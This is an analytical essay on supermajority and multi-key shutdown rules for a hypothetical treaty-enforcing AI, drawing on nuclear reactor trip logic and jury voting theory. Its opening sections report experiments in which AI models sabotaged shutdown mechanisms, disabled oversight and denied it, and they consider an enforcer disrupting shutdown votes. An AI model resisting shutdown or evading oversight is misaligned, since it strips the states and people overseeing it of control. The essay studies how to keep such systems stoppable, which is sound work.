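# Supermajority and Multi-Key Shutdown Rules for a Treaty-Enforcing AI System

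## What a treaty-enforcing AI is and why its shutdown rule is hard to set

A treaty-enforcing AI, or enforcer, is a hypothetical AI system that a group of states would charge with enforcing a treaty among them. It would watch for breaches and apply the treaty's penalties without waiting for any government's order. A party is a state that has signed the treaty and has a say in shutting the enforcer down. Before switching it on, the parties would have to settle how many of them must agree to switch it off. If a few are enough, a state that cheats can enlist a few allies and end the enforcement, but if nearly all must agree, a faulty enforcer may go on punishing innocent states while the parties argue.

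No treaty-enforcing AI exists, and governments are at a much earlier stage. By September 2026, the United States and China had proposed a way to alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security, as Sedensky (2026) reported in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*. Two months later, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) were still exploring how far the two countries could check each other's AI commitments in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. Even an ambitious draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which would ban artificial superintelligence, leaves enforcement to states. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists sanctions and asset restrictions and, if those fail, narrow cyber or military operations against the offending facilities.

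States might still want an enforcer because nobody can trust the parties to a treaty to report violations. *Smart treaties* (2025), which looks at treaties written as self-executing computer code, starts from this problem. A third party has to report violations instead, and if that third party is human, enforcement is no longer automatic. *Farewell to Westphalia* (2025) proposes a trained bot for this role. In its example, a treaty on the treatment of prisoners, the bot judges whether a state is behaving acceptably, its report triggers penalties, and the parties jointly monitor its software.

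In a hypothetical treaty, fifteen states agree to cap the computing power that anyone may use for a single AI training run, the long computation that produces a new model. An AI system enforces the cap by reading meters built into AI chips. When a run exceeds the cap, the system sends a command that locks the chips of the state responsible. Each state has one vote on shutting the system down.

### The nearest legal proposal

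In the legal literature, the closest work to a description of a treaty-enforcing AI is Maas and Olasunkanmi's *Treaty-Following AI* (2025), a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI. It covers a different kind of system: AI agents that a state runs for its own purposes, such as logistics, trade or intelligence. (An agent is a system that carries out a task by itself after a plain-language instruction.) A treaty-following agent would obey its government unless that meant breaching a designated treaty. Before acting, it would look for treaty provisions that might apply and consider their plausible readings. Where the text was unclear, it could turn to other international law or to the rulings of a tribunal attached to the treaty. It would then estimate how likely the act was to count as a breach, and refuse if the risk was higher than the treaty allows.

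Among the fifteen states, this would mean that a government's own agents declined to launch an oversized run, and no state would lock another's chips. Maas and Olasunkanmi expect each state to keep the power to pause its agents immediately. One state can reasonably hold that power because the pause idles only its own agents. Pausing an enforcer frees some other state from enforcement, so states have to make that decision jointly. One variant of the proposal comes closer to an enforcer, since the treaty obliges each party to run separate agents that police private AI agents within its borders.

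In 2025 Maas and Olasunkanmi judged existing agents too brittle for their scheme, and some of their reasons also apply to an enforcer. A model's written reasoning may not be the reasoning that produced its verdict, and training can push it towards the reading of a treaty that its own government would like. *Mind The Gap* (2026) questions the scheme's related assumption that a model can reflect on a legal question and reach a decision. Maas and Olasunkanmi would tie the agents to a human tribunal with authority over what the treaty means. An enforcer would probably need one too, since some parties will call for a shutdown because they think it has misread the treaty, even when it has not malfunctioned.

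### Two ways to get a shutdown wrong

Suppose Northland, one of the fifteen, starts a training run far over the cap. The enforcer detects it and locks Northland's chips, as the treaty provides. Northland declares the meters defective, calls a vote to shut down the enforcer, and pressures the states that buy its gas. Enough of them vote with Northland to shut the enforcer down, and Northland finishes its run. This is a wrongful halt, the shutdown of an enforcer that was working properly.

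Suppose instead that a software update makes the enforcer misread the meters on a new type of chip. It locks the data centres of Westland, which has broken no rule, and Westland's hospitals lose the software that reads their scans. Westland calls a vote, and nine states vote to stop the enforcer, but the treaty requires ten. Of the six that refuse, two are pleased to see a rival in trouble and four want an engineer's report first. The enforcer goes on to lock the data centres of the next country that has installed the new chip. This is a failed halt, in which a faulty enforcer keeps running because the vote to stop it fell short.

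When states vote on a shutdown, a wrongful cutoff and a justified one can look much alike. A state whose chips have been shut off says that the meters are wrong, and fourteen other states, each with its own interests, must decide whether to believe it. The enforcer's records may not settle the matter. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous systems, describes experiments in which AI models disabled the mechanisms meant to oversee them and then denied it.

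Even a low threshold doesn't rule out failed halts. Perez's plainest example is an escalator, which anyone present may stop. In February 2026 a man fell at the foot of one in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button, and he died ten days later. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicizing its escalator buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and injure riders. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled someone. Even airline pilots, who are trained for the decision, break off only about 3% of the unstable landing approaches that the rules tell them to abandon, by one measure Perez cites.

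An enforcer might also resist shutdown. Perez reports an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. Those scenarios were artificial, but models also resisted in roughly 16% of cases in a benchmark built on realistic ones, which is still too often for a system with power over fifteen countries' chips. Perez concludes that a stop must rest on controls that the AI cannot alter. For the fifteen states, this would mean that a successful vote cancels the digital credential that the chips check before they obey a lock command.

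### What a shutdown rule has to settle

Any such rule determines who holds the votes or keys, how many holders must agree, whether the accused state may take part, what happens if they reach no decision, how long a decision takes and whether anyone can reverse it. Perez would also ask what evidence justifies a stop and whose expertise counts in judging it. Few of these questions are settled for any AI system. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists as open questions who should control an AI off switch, what new institution might run an international one and how to prevent illegitimate control of it.

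If fifteen ambassadors vote for a shutdown, somebody must carry out the result, and that person can stall. If fifteen governments each hold a cryptographic key instead, and the chips accept a shutdown order once ten have signed it, the order takes effect automatically, but anyone who steals a key can sign too. The voters or key holders could also be judges or engineers, and some could have more votes than others. Whoever they are, the system has to check their identity. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

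The number of holders who must agree is the threshold, written k of n. At three of fifteen, Northland and two allies can end enforcement. At fifteen of fifteen, every party has a veto, meaning it can block an action alone, so a single state that welcomes Westland's troubles can prolong them. Two thirds, or ten of fifteen, is a supermajority, meaning a threshold above one half. Six refusals then leave only nine votes, so six is the blocking minority, the smallest group that can prevent the action. In general, the blocking minority is n − k + 1. Each time k rises by one, Northland needs one more ally to cause a wrongful halt, but it takes one fewer refusal to block a needed one.

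For the same reason, powerful states may not accept a rule that counts every state's vote equally. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of rules built into AI chips, considers letting k of n states change those rules. According to the study, if a state lacked the votes to block a change, the others could throttle the chips it relies on, so major states would bargain for something close to a veto.

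Recusal, a rule that bars the accused party from voting in its own case, has a small numerical effect and is awkward in practice, though it seems fair. If Northland may vote, it needs nine allies to reach ten votes. If it may not, it needs ten allies out of the remaining fourteen members. (Two thirds of fourteen, rounded up, is also ten.) Under recusal, then, the cheat needs one more ally, and so does Westland. In Westland's story, its vote was one of the nine in favor, and without it the motion fails by two votes instead of one. Recusal is awkward because, when the enforcer is faulty, the accused is its first victim and has the best evidence of the fault.

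A wrongful halt helps Northland only if it lasts long enough for a training run to finish, which may take weeks or months, whereas Westland's hospitals start to suffer in the first hour. This favors short halts that a few votes can trigger and that end unless more votes confirm them, though a state with a few loyal allies could call one after another.

Reversing a halt needs its own rule. In June 2026, by Perez's account, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its strongest models. The company could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The government disclosed no specific security finding. Anthropic restored access in stages and fully reopened it on 1 July, nineteen days after the order, once it had trained a filter against the weakness at issue. In that case, a single government could order the halt. If the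 fifteen states needed ten votes to restart their enforcer, Northland and five allies could keep it off indefinitely, even though six votes would not have been enough to stop it.

Shutting down the enforcer also raises the question of what to do with the chips it has already locked. Perez notes that abruptly stopping a chemical plant can cause the release the stop was meant to prevent, and that instructions an AI system has already sent remain after it is halted. If the chips stay locked, Westland gains nothing from winning its vote. If every lock opens, states that really did break the cap also regain the use of their chips. And a model that Northland trains during a wrongful halt will still exist after the enforcer comes back.

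### Two thirds to stop, one third to continue

The remaining choice is the default, meaning what happens if the parties do not agree. The treaty might say that the enforcer runs unless two thirds of the parties vote to stop it, or that it stops unless one third vote to continue. If everyone votes, the two rules give the same result except when exactly two thirds vote to stop. With fifteen parties, a split of ten to stop and five to continue would meet both thresholds, so the equivalent of requiring ten votes to stop is requiring six votes to continue.

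The rules part company as soon as somebody stays silent.

| Votes to stop | Votes to continue | Absent or undecided | Rule: ten votes to stop | Rule: six votes to continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | stops | stops |
| 9 | 6 | 0 | runs | runs |
| 9 | 5 | 1 | runs | stops |
| 8 | 3 | 4 | runs | stops |
| 0 | 0 | 15 | runs | stops |

One silent party is enough to make the two rules give different results, because silence has the same effect as a vote to continue under the first rule and a vote to stop under the second. Counting only the votes cast can change the result again. In the fourth row, eight of the eleven states that voted want to stop. That is 73%, more than two thirds, so the enforcer would stop.

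The choice also changes what a cheating state must do to escape enforcement. Under the first rule, Northland must persuade nine governments to vote openly for ending enforcement against it. Under the second, it only needs nine of them not to vote, which is a smaller favour to ask and easier to deny afterwards. If the enforcer is faulty, however, the second rule has the advantage. A system that resisted shutdown could survive under the first rule by disrupting the vote, since every lost ballot helps it, while under the second rule a disrupted vote would shut it down. Which default is safer therefore depends on whether the parties have more to fear from each other or from the AI, and they may disagree about that too.

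No treaty-enforcing AI exists, so the evidence has to come from institutions that already divide the power to stop or start something. The first is nuclear reactors, whose engineers have quantified both kinds of error. Juries show whether people vote differently when the threshold rises. The United Nations Security Council's sanctions and the "snapback" clause of the Iran nuclear deal both let a single state decide the outcome, but with opposite defaults. Similarly, members can vote to stop a chemical weapons inspection, whereas a nuclear test inspection needs a vote to start. One member brought the World Trade Organization's appeals court to a standstill without any vote to stop it, and in the European Union two accused governments could protect each other. The split keys behind the internet's address system and the emergency councils of blockchains are closer to what an enforcer would need,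 because people hold keys to an automatic system. The last examples are published proposals for AI chips and AI treaties, which would apply such rules to AI itself.

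## Reactor shutdown logic and the arithmetic of thresholds

A nuclear power reactor has a protection system that can shut it down automatically within seconds. Sensors track quantities such as power, pressure and water level. When enough of their readings cross a set limit, control rods drop into the core and stop the nuclear reaction, which engineers call a trip or a scram. The system can stop a healthy reactor (a false trip) or leave a dangerous one running (a missed trip), and a vote on a treaty enforcer can go wrong in the same two ways. Engineers have worked for decades on how many sensors should have to agree, and their arithmetic also applies to votes, as long as the voters' motives don't affect how they vote.

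### How four sensors shut down a reactor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, which covers a common American design, illustrates the sequence with an example about pressure. Four instruments measure the pressure in the tank that keeps the cooling water from boiling. Each controls an electronic switch that stays on while the pressure is normal. If one instrument reads more than 2,385 pounds per square inch, its switch turns off and the reactor keeps running. If any of the other three switches also turns off, the logic circuits cut the current to a coil that holds a circuit breaker closed. The breaker opens, the machinery that holds up the control rods loses power, and the rods fall.

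Under two-out-of-four voting, a reactor shuts down when any two of its four channels, each made up of an instrument and its electronics, detect a problem. The channels report to two identical sets of logic circuits, called trains, each with its own breaker. Opening either breaker drops all the control rods, so a shutdown requires two channels to agree but only one train to act. A treaty could copy this by requiring ten of its fifteen member states to vote for a shutdown, then letting any one of several offices cancel the enforcer's credential, so that no single official could delay the shutdown.

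A channel votes to trip by switching off, so a channel that loses power also counts as a vote to trip. The NRC describes loss of power as the most likely failure. A treaty would work the same way if it let the enforcer run only while enough states voted to continue. One dead channel does not stop the reactor, because a trip requires a second vote, but it leaves the plant one fault away from a false trip until somebody repairs it.

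### Why two out of four

If any one of four channels could trigger a shutdown, a single broken sensor could stop the plant, while requiring all four to agree would let a single broken sensor prevent a shutdown. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) notes in Safety Guide SSG-39 that extra channels make a shutdown more reliable but also raise the chance of a spurious one, and that designers commonly use voting to balance the two.

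Criterion 21 of the US General Design Criteria, as reproduced by CustomsMobile in August 2026, requires that no single failure disable a reactor's protection system. Taking a channel out of service must not reduce redundancy below the required level unless the operator can otherwise show that the system remains reliable.

The NRC's *RTS Instrumentation*, part of the standard operating rules for a newer Westinghouse reactor, the AP1000, explains why the reactor uses four channels. A trip needs two, one more may be out for testing, and another may fail. Three working channels are enough for safety, and the fourth lets the plant run indefinitely while one is out of service. When a technician bypasses a channel, the logic changes to two out of three. Drafters of a treaty could count the same way, starting with the votes a shutdown needs and adding the number of states likely to be absent or mistaken.

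Trip thresholds vary even within one reactor. *Reliability Study* (Eide, Beck and colleagues, 1998) lists the trip signals of a typical Westinghouse plant. Most need two of four, but one of two is enough for a pair of signals that guard against a power surge when the reactor is at or near zero power. A false trip probably costs little then, since the plant is selling little electricity. By the same logic, a treaty might let a few states pause a single enforcement action but require many votes to switch off the AI system.

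### The two error rates

Suppose that each of n channels errs with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least k of them err at once is

P(at least k of n) = the sum, for i from k to n, of C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i channels from n. A false trip requires k channels to raise a false alarm. A missed trip requires n − k + 1 channels to stay silent, which is the blocking minority. The same formula therefore gives both error rates.

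A two-out-of-four rule shuts down the reactor when at least two of its four channels signal a trip. If each channel is independently wrong 1% of the time in either direction, the chance that exactly two raise a false alarm is 6 × 0.01² × 0.99², or 0.0588%, since there are six possible pairs. Including three or four false alarms brings the false-trip rate to 0.0592%. A trip is missed only when at least three channels fail to signal. The chance that exactly three fail is 4 × 0.01³ × 0.99, and adding the tiny chance that all four fail gives about 0.0004%.

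The table repeats the calculation for every threshold. Its last two columns allow for channels that fail together, which the next part explains.

| Channels needed | False trips, independent | Missed trips, independent | False trips, 5% shared | Missed trips, 5% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 3.9% | 0.000001% | 3.8% | 0.05% |
| 2 of 4 | 0.06% | 0.0004% | 0.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 4 | 0.0004% | 0.06% | 0.05% | 0.10% |
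| 4 of 4 | 0.000001% | 3.9% | 0.05% | 3.8% |

If the channels are independent, moving from one of four to two of four cuts false trips by a factor of about 67. Missed trips become roughly 400 times as common, but they are still only one in 250,000. Requiring three of four swaps the two error rates, which is worse if a missed trip is the more dangerous error. When a technician bypasses one channel under the two-of-four rule, leaving two of three, both rates become about 0.03%, so false trips fall by half and missed trips become 75 times as common.

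In a real reactor, most sensor failures produce a vote to trip, according to Lochbaum (2013), in *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11*, so false alarms are more common than missed alarms. States may instead fail to vote for a needed shutdown more often than they vote for an unneeded one, because voting to stop an enforcer takes a decision and failing to vote does not.

### When channels fail together

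The formula assumes that channels fail independently, but one fire can disable several of them, and one technician can miscalibrate all four. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The simplest way to account for it is with a beta factor, which *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) defines as the probability that a failure in one channel affects all the working channels.

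Suppose beta is 5%. Each channel still errs 1% of the time, but 0.05 percentage points of that now come from a failure shared by all four channels, and the other 0.95 from the channel's own failures. Under a two-out-of-four rule, a missed trip requires either the shared failure or at least three separate ones. The probability of a missed trip is therefore about 0.0503%, roughly 127 times the rate for independent channels.

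Almost all of that figure comes from failures the channels share, so changing the threshold hardly affects it. A one-out-of-four rule would still miss 0.05% of trips and would stop a healthy reactor 3.8% of the time. A hundred identical channels would also miss 0.05%.

Five per cent is an example, and real values vary widely. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), on digital reactor systems, reproduces a scoring scheme by Humphreys in which the worst marks in all eight categories give a beta of 0.3 and the best give 0.001. If each channel still has a 1% chance of failing, the chance of a missed trip would range from 0.3% down to 0.0014%. The beta factor is also crude, since it assumes that a shared cause disables every channel. The alternative alpha-factor model, which O'Connor and Mosleh describe as one of the most widely adopted, uses the observed ratio of common-cause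 to independent failures.

Common causes matter even more in the reactor record than in this example. Eide and colleagues evaluated about 15,000 events at American Westinghouse plants from 1984 to 1995. They estimated that, without operator action, the protection system would fail to trip about once in 45,000 demands, and that common-cause failures made up about 95% of that risk. No complete failure occurred in those years, so they built the estimate from failures of individual parts.

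The largest contributor, at 46%, was a pair of circuit cards, one in each train, that pass the trip signal to the breakers. The switches in the voting channels contributed 11.5%. Much of the risk therefore lay in the parts that acted on the vote. Maintenance work at one plant disabled both cards in 1989 while the reactor was shut down, and staff found the fault before restarting.

Two earlier failures also came after the vote. At the Salem plant in New Jersey in 1983, the breakers did not open when they received the signal. Lochbaum blames a maintenance practice that in effect glued the trip relays in place. At Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1980, the protection system correctly ordered a shutdown, but 76 of the 185 control rods failed to go in fully. Inserting them all took four tries over nearly fifteen minutes. The equivalent for the fifteen states would be a valid vote to stop the enforcer,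 after which the chips kept obeying its lock commands.

*Lessons from Forsmark Electrical Event* (Koshy, 2010) describes how a maintenance error in the switchyard outside Sweden's Forsmark plant in 2006 led to a voltage surge inside it. The surge knocked out two of the four battery-backed power supplies at once, and with them half of the emergency cooling. Any two of the four were enough to cool the core, so the remaining two sufficed, but they were vulnerable to the same failure and kept working by luck. Koshy, an NRC official who served on the international group that studied the event, concludes that identical backups protect against random failures but do little or nothing against failures with a shared cause.

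Forsmark also shows that a default meant to be safe can backfire. When two power supplies failed, the control logic treated the loss of power as a signal to open relief valves. This slowed the remaining pumps in restoring the reactor's water level. A treaty might similarly require every chip lock to open whenever the enforcer loses contact, which would help Westland's hospitals but also any cheat able to cut the connection.

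The usual remedy for shared failures is diversity, meaning backups that work in different ways. A diverse backup can still share a component with the original. The IAEA warns that two manufacturers may use the same processor or license the same operating system, so different brand names are weak evidence of diversity. The NRC could once usually assume that shared failures came from slow processes such as corrosion, which give inspectors time to notice, but a software error can be present in every copy from the first day. According to another IAEA report, experts still debate how to show that a digital system has no such fault.

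Eide and colleagues estimated that the chance of failure fell by about 75% when an operator could also trip the reactor with a separate manual switch, mainly because the manual signal bypasses the circuit cards. One operator can safely hold that power because they seldom have a reason to stop a reactor that is running normally. But among the fifteen states, whoever holds such a switch will come under pressure from Northland.

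### The range of workable thresholds

Sensors can fail alone or together, but states can also vote against what they know. The following model and its numbers are invented for illustration. Let c be the number of states that will always vote to stop an enforcer that is working properly, meaning the state violating the treaty and its committed allies. Let b be the number that will always refuse to stop a faulty enforcer, perhaps because the fault is hurting a rival.

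The c hostile votes must fall short of the threshold, so k has to be greater than c. When the enforcer is faulty, at most n − b states are willing to stop it, so k can be no higher than n − b. If a of those willing states are absent, the limit falls by a:

c < k ≤ n − b − a

Northland has three firm allies, so c is 4. Suppose five states would refuse to help Westland whatever the engineers found, so b is 5. With fifteen states, k can be anything from 5 to 10. The two-thirds rule requires ten votes, so it works only if all ten willing states take part. If two of them are absent because of a political crisis at home or lost keys, the range shrinks to between 5 and 8, and the remaining states could not stop the enforcer under the two-thirds rule, however obvious the fault.

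If the treaty instead requires votes to continue, the two absences count in Northland's favour, giving it six votes rather than four. The lower limit rises to 7 and the upper limit stays at 10, so the treaty should require between six and nine votes to continue. Both defaults leave four workable thresholds, but the absences shorten the range from opposite ends.

Recusal shifts the range of k without widening it. If the accused state cannot vote, Northland's side has three votes out of fourteen and Westland's case has at most nine, so k can be from 4 to 9. A two-thirds rule still requires ten votes, so in this example a treaty that combined it with recusal could never stop a faulty enforcer, even if every willing state voted for shutdown.

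### Honest mistakes

The figures so far hold only if every state without a motive judges correctly. Suppose instead that each of the eleven states outside Northland's group mistakes a sound enforcer for a faulty one 5% of the time. At k = 5, the group has four votes and needs only one mistaken vote from the other states. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^11, or 43%. At k = 8, the group needs four mistaken votes, and the chance falls to 0.16%.

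Ten states are willing to stop the enforcer when it is faulty. If each recognizes the fault 90% of the time, there is a 93% chance that at least eight do and a 35% chance that all ten do. The table gives the corresponding errors for every threshold in the range, both with all ten states present and with two absent.

| Votes needed to stop, of 15 | Wrongful halt of a sound enforcer | Failed halt of a faulty one | Failed halt with two willing states absent |
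|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43% | 0.015% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 10% | 0.16% | 3.8% |
| 7 | 1.5% | 1.3% | 19% |
| 8 | 0.16% | 7.0% | 57% |
| 9 | 0.01% | 26% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 65% | 100% |

If everyone votes, the two error rates are about equal at a threshold of seven votes, which is less than a majority. Eight is better than seven once a wrongful halt weighs more than about four times as much as a failed one, counting both how often each situation arises and how much damage the error does. Ten is better than nine only if that ratio is above 3,600, because requiring nine votes already makes wrongful halts very rare, and requiring a tenth mostly prevents justified ones.

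This case against two thirds depends on the guess that Northland has only three allies. If it has six, there are seven hostile votes, and a threshold of eight fails 34% of the time because one mistake among the other eight states is enough. A threshold of ten fails only 0.6% of the time. The safest threshold depends much more on how many states a cheat can recruit than on how carefully the honest ones judge, and the cheat knows the threshold before it starts recruiting.

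These figures are for a single vote, and Northland can ask for another. At 1.5% a vote, twenty votes would give it about a 26% chance of at least one wrongful halt if the honest states' errors were independent from vote to vote. If a halt needed eight votes, the chance over twenty votes would be about 3%. On the same assumption, a second vote under the ten-vote rule would raise Westland's chance of relief from 35% to 58%, but a state that missed the fault the first time will probably miss it again unless someone brings new evidence. A limit on repeat motions with an exception for new evidence would therefore hold Northland back more than Westland.

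The model also holds each state's accuracy fixed while the threshold changes, although people may vote differently when they know how many others must agree.

### Voters who make the same mistake

The table assumes that the honest states err independently. Suppose that in one case out of twenty the same misleading report convinces all ten willing states that a faulty enforcer is sound. With a threshold of seven votes, the chance of a failed halt rises from 1.3% to 6.2%. With a threshold of five, it rises from almost nothing to 5%, and no threshold can bring it below that. Shared error can also help Northland, since a forged engineering report that fooled all eleven honest states would give it every vote, enough to satisfy even a unanimity rule.

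The fifteen governments seem likely to share errors, because they would all start from the same chip meter readings and much of their evidence about the enforcer would come from its own records. A faulty or deceptive system could mislead them all at once. Governments that asked an AI model to analyse the records might also have used the same model, much as the two manufacturers used the same processor.

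Separate sources of evidence would therefore help more than a few extra voters. For example, some chips could carry a second meter of a different design, and some states could have inspectors who read the logs without going through the enforcer. The states would also have to reach their own conclusions before hearing one another's, because three small states that always follow a larger neighbour's judgment add three votes but no information.

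### When no threshold is safe

No threshold k can prevent both wrongful and failed halts once c + b reaches n. If, among fifteen states, eight would back a cheat and seven would refuse to help a victim, k would have to be at least nine to prevent a wrongful halt and at most eight to prevent a failed one. If two willing states are absent, no threshold works once c + b reaches thirteen.

This can happen even if no state is hostile to the treaty in general. A country may vote for Northland, its gas supplier, when Northland is accused, and a year later withhold its vote from Westland, an old enemy. It then counts in both c and b. If as many as f states might behave badly in each kind of case, the workable thresholds run from f + 1 to n − f, and there are none once f reaches half of n. With fifteen states and f equal to seven, only a threshold of eight works, and if one of the willing states is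 absent, no threshold does.

Weighted votes replace the number of states in the formula with the sum of their weights. Suppose that three of the fifteen are large and have five votes each, and the other twelve have one each, which makes 27 votes. Northland still has three allies and five states still refuse to help Westland, but the result now depends on which states they are:

| Large states in Northland's group of four | Large states among the five refusers | Workable thresholds, of 27 votes |
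|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 to 22 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 to 18 |
| 2 | 2 | 13 to 14 |
| 3 | 3 | none |

If one willing large state were absent, the upper limit in the second row would fall from 18 to 13, and the third row would have no workable threshold. Two thirds of 27 votes is 18, so ten votes can block a shutdown, and any two large states together have that many. Such weights make the treaty very sensitive to relations between two or three governments.

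Besides weighting votes, a shutdown rule can go beyond a simple count by considering where the votes come from, as in a scheme Lochbaum describes from boiling water reactors. Four sensors form two pairs, and a shutdown needs at least one sensor from each pair, so two sensors in the same pair cannot cause it on their own. If each sensor independently errs 1% of the time, the false trip rate is 0.04%, somewhat lower than under two out of four, and the missed trip rate is 0.02%, about fifty times as high as under two out of four.

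The fifteen states could divide into one bloc of eight and one of seven and require at least three votes from each. If Northland and its three allies all belong to the bloc of eight, they can supply that bloc's three votes themselves, but they need three states in the other bloc to vote with them by honest mistake. At a 5% error rate, the chance of that is 0.4%, whereas they would succeed 10% of the time under a plain six-vote rule. However, if the five states that refuse to help Westland all belong to the bloc of seven, only two votes are left there, and the enforcer keeps running even if every other state votes to stop it.

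## Jury votes and how a higher threshold changes behaviour

A juror or a government may vote differently when the threshold changes, whereas a pressure gauge gives the same reading however many gauges must agree. If votes do change, knowing the threshold is not enough to predict the error rates.

The study of voting accuracy began with a theorem that the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters are each right more often than not and err independently, a majority is more reliable than any one voter, and it approaches certainty as the group grows. With three voters who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4%. With fifteen such voters, the probability is 95%. The theorem assumes that everyone votes on their own evidence.

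### Why a juror might vote against the evidence

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, argued that requiring a unanimous verdict, usually meant to protect the innocent, can make wrongful convictions more likely. Suppose each of twelve jurors forms a private impression that is right 70% of the time, and one of them thinks the defendant innocent. Under unanimity, this juror's vote affects the verdict only if the other eleven all vote guilty. If those eleven voted on their impressions, eleven impressions point to guilt and one to innocence. Starting from even odds, that makes guilt about 4,800 times as likely as innocence, so the juror should vote guilty too.

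All twelve can reason this way, but if they always voted guilty, their votes would carry no information and would give nobody a reason to set a doubt aside. The stable outcome lies in between. A juror who leans towards innocence votes guilty with some probability s, just high enough that the other jurors' guilty votes exactly balance the doubt. For a jury of n, that means

((0.7 + 0.3s) / (0.3 + 0.7s))^(n − 1) = 7/3

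In this example, under unanimity, jurors whose own evidence points to innocence vote to convict 31% of the time on a jury of three, 65% on a jury of six and 86% on a jury of fifteen. Juries of those sizes would convict an innocent defendant 14%, 19% and 21% of the time, and would acquit about half of the guilty. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found much lower rates of both errors under many other rules, including simple majority. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* notes that people who think convicting the innocent is worse than freeing the guilty would naturally raise the hurdle for conviction, yet under unanimity the risk to the innocent never falls to zero, however large the jury.

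The same reasoning applies, less strongly, to a two-thirds threshold. If stopping an enforcer takes ten votes of fifteen, a government's vote is decisive only when exactly nine others vote to stop. A government that has found no fault would then count nine findings of a fault and six of no fault, including its own, which makes a fault about thirteen times as likely as not. The table compares governments that vote on their own evidence with governments that reason strategically. It assumes that all fifteen want the right result, that each is right 70% of the time, that a fault is as likely as not before any evidence, and that stopping a sound system is as bad as failing to stop a faulty one.

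| Votes needed to stop, of 15 | Wrongful halt, own evidence | Failed halt, own evidence | Wrongful halt, strategic | Failed halt, strategic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 28% | 5.6% | 14% |
| 12 | 0.01% | 70% | 11% | 23% |
| 15 | 0.000001% | 99.5% | 21% | 48% |

Strategic governments would cause more wrongful halts as the threshold rose. They would follow their own evidence more often if they thought faults were rare or wrongful halts especially harmful. The same problem could arise in reverse if the enforcer needed all fifteen signatures to keep running. A government that suspected a fault would know that its refusal mattered only when the other fourteen had signed, and it might sign as well. On the same assumptions, a faulty enforcer would get all fifteen signatures 21% of the time.

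### What people did in the laboratory

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested the theory on groups of three and six. Each member privately saw a ball from one of two jars, one standing for guilt and the other for innocence, and the ball indicated the correct jar 70% of the time. Some groups convicted by majority and others only unanimously. Some groups deliberated before voting, but the figures below are for those that did not.

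| Group and rule | Voted guilty against innocent evidence: theory | Voted guilty against innocent evidence: observed | Innocent convicted: theory | Innocent convicted: implied by observed votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, majority | 0% | 6% | 22% | 27% |
| 6, majority | 0% | 21% | 7% | 25% |
| 3, unanimity | 31% | 36% | 14% | 17% |
| 6, unanimity | 65% | 48% | 19% | 7% |

The last column is calculated from the observed votes, assuming that members with guilty evidence always voted guilty, as nearly all of them did.

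The theory correctly predicted that people vote against their own evidence under unanimity, and do so more in larger groups, but it was wrong about the verdicts. Larger unanimous groups convicted fewer innocents than small ones, and in groups of six, unanimity protected the innocent better than majority rule did. The probability of a unanimous conviction is the product of each member's probability of voting to convict, so small departures from the theory have large effects. When each member of a six-person group ignores evidence of innocence 48% of the time instead of 65%, wrongful convictions fall from 19% to 7%. If fifteen governments each ignored evidence against a halt 60% of the time instead of the predicted 86%, the probability of a wrongful unanimous halt would be 0.7% instead of 21%.

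For a treaty, this suggests that a higher threshold would still reduce wrongful halts, but by less than it would if voters didn't change their behaviour. The evidence is thin, because it comes from experiments in which students drew coloured balls and voted. Ambassadors, unlike the students, have advisers who can work out when a vote is decisive.

Ambassadors may also vote aloud and in turn. The economists Dekel and Piccione showed in 2000 that the jury predictions still hold when jurors vote one after another. But *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* reports paired experiments on simultaneous and sequential voting, in which people behaved quite differently when they voted in sequence. A treaty that sets the threshold but not the order of voting therefore leaves the rule incomplete.

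### Talking before the vote

Jurors discuss a case before they vote, and so would ambassadors. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds discussion and mistrials to the jury model and gives conditions under which either makes honest voting a stable outcome. Unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule. Discussion helps because jurors who share their impressions honestly end up with the same evidence, and they will agree if they also want the same standard of proof. Mistrials help because a lone vote to convict can prevent an acquittal, so a juror can no longer assume that the vote matters only when everyone else has voted guilty.

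A failed vote to shut down the enforcer resembles a mistrial because the states can vote again, but a faulty enforcer would keep locking chips in the meantime. Discussion is less promising because Northland will report broken meters whatever its engineers found, and a government that buys Northland's gas may exaggerate a small doubt. Raw meter logs that any state can check would be more useful than governments' statements. Feddersen told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity seems to promote discussion less well than some people had thought.

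Another remedy is to change the ballot. Under unanimity, a member with weak contrary evidence must either block the proposal or hide the evidence. Mapping Ignorance's *Majority with veto rule versus unanimity* (2018) summarizes research on rules that let members vote an ordinary no, which registers doubt without blocking, or cast a veto. For every problem in the model, some rule of this kind is efficient, and requiring a majority of vetoes to block a proposal is close to efficient in large groups. The fifteen states might stop the enforcer on eight votes unless six states veto. The five states that always refuse a shutdown in order to help Westland could not save a faulty enforcer by themselves, and a confident group of honest states could still block Northland.

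### Voters who want different things

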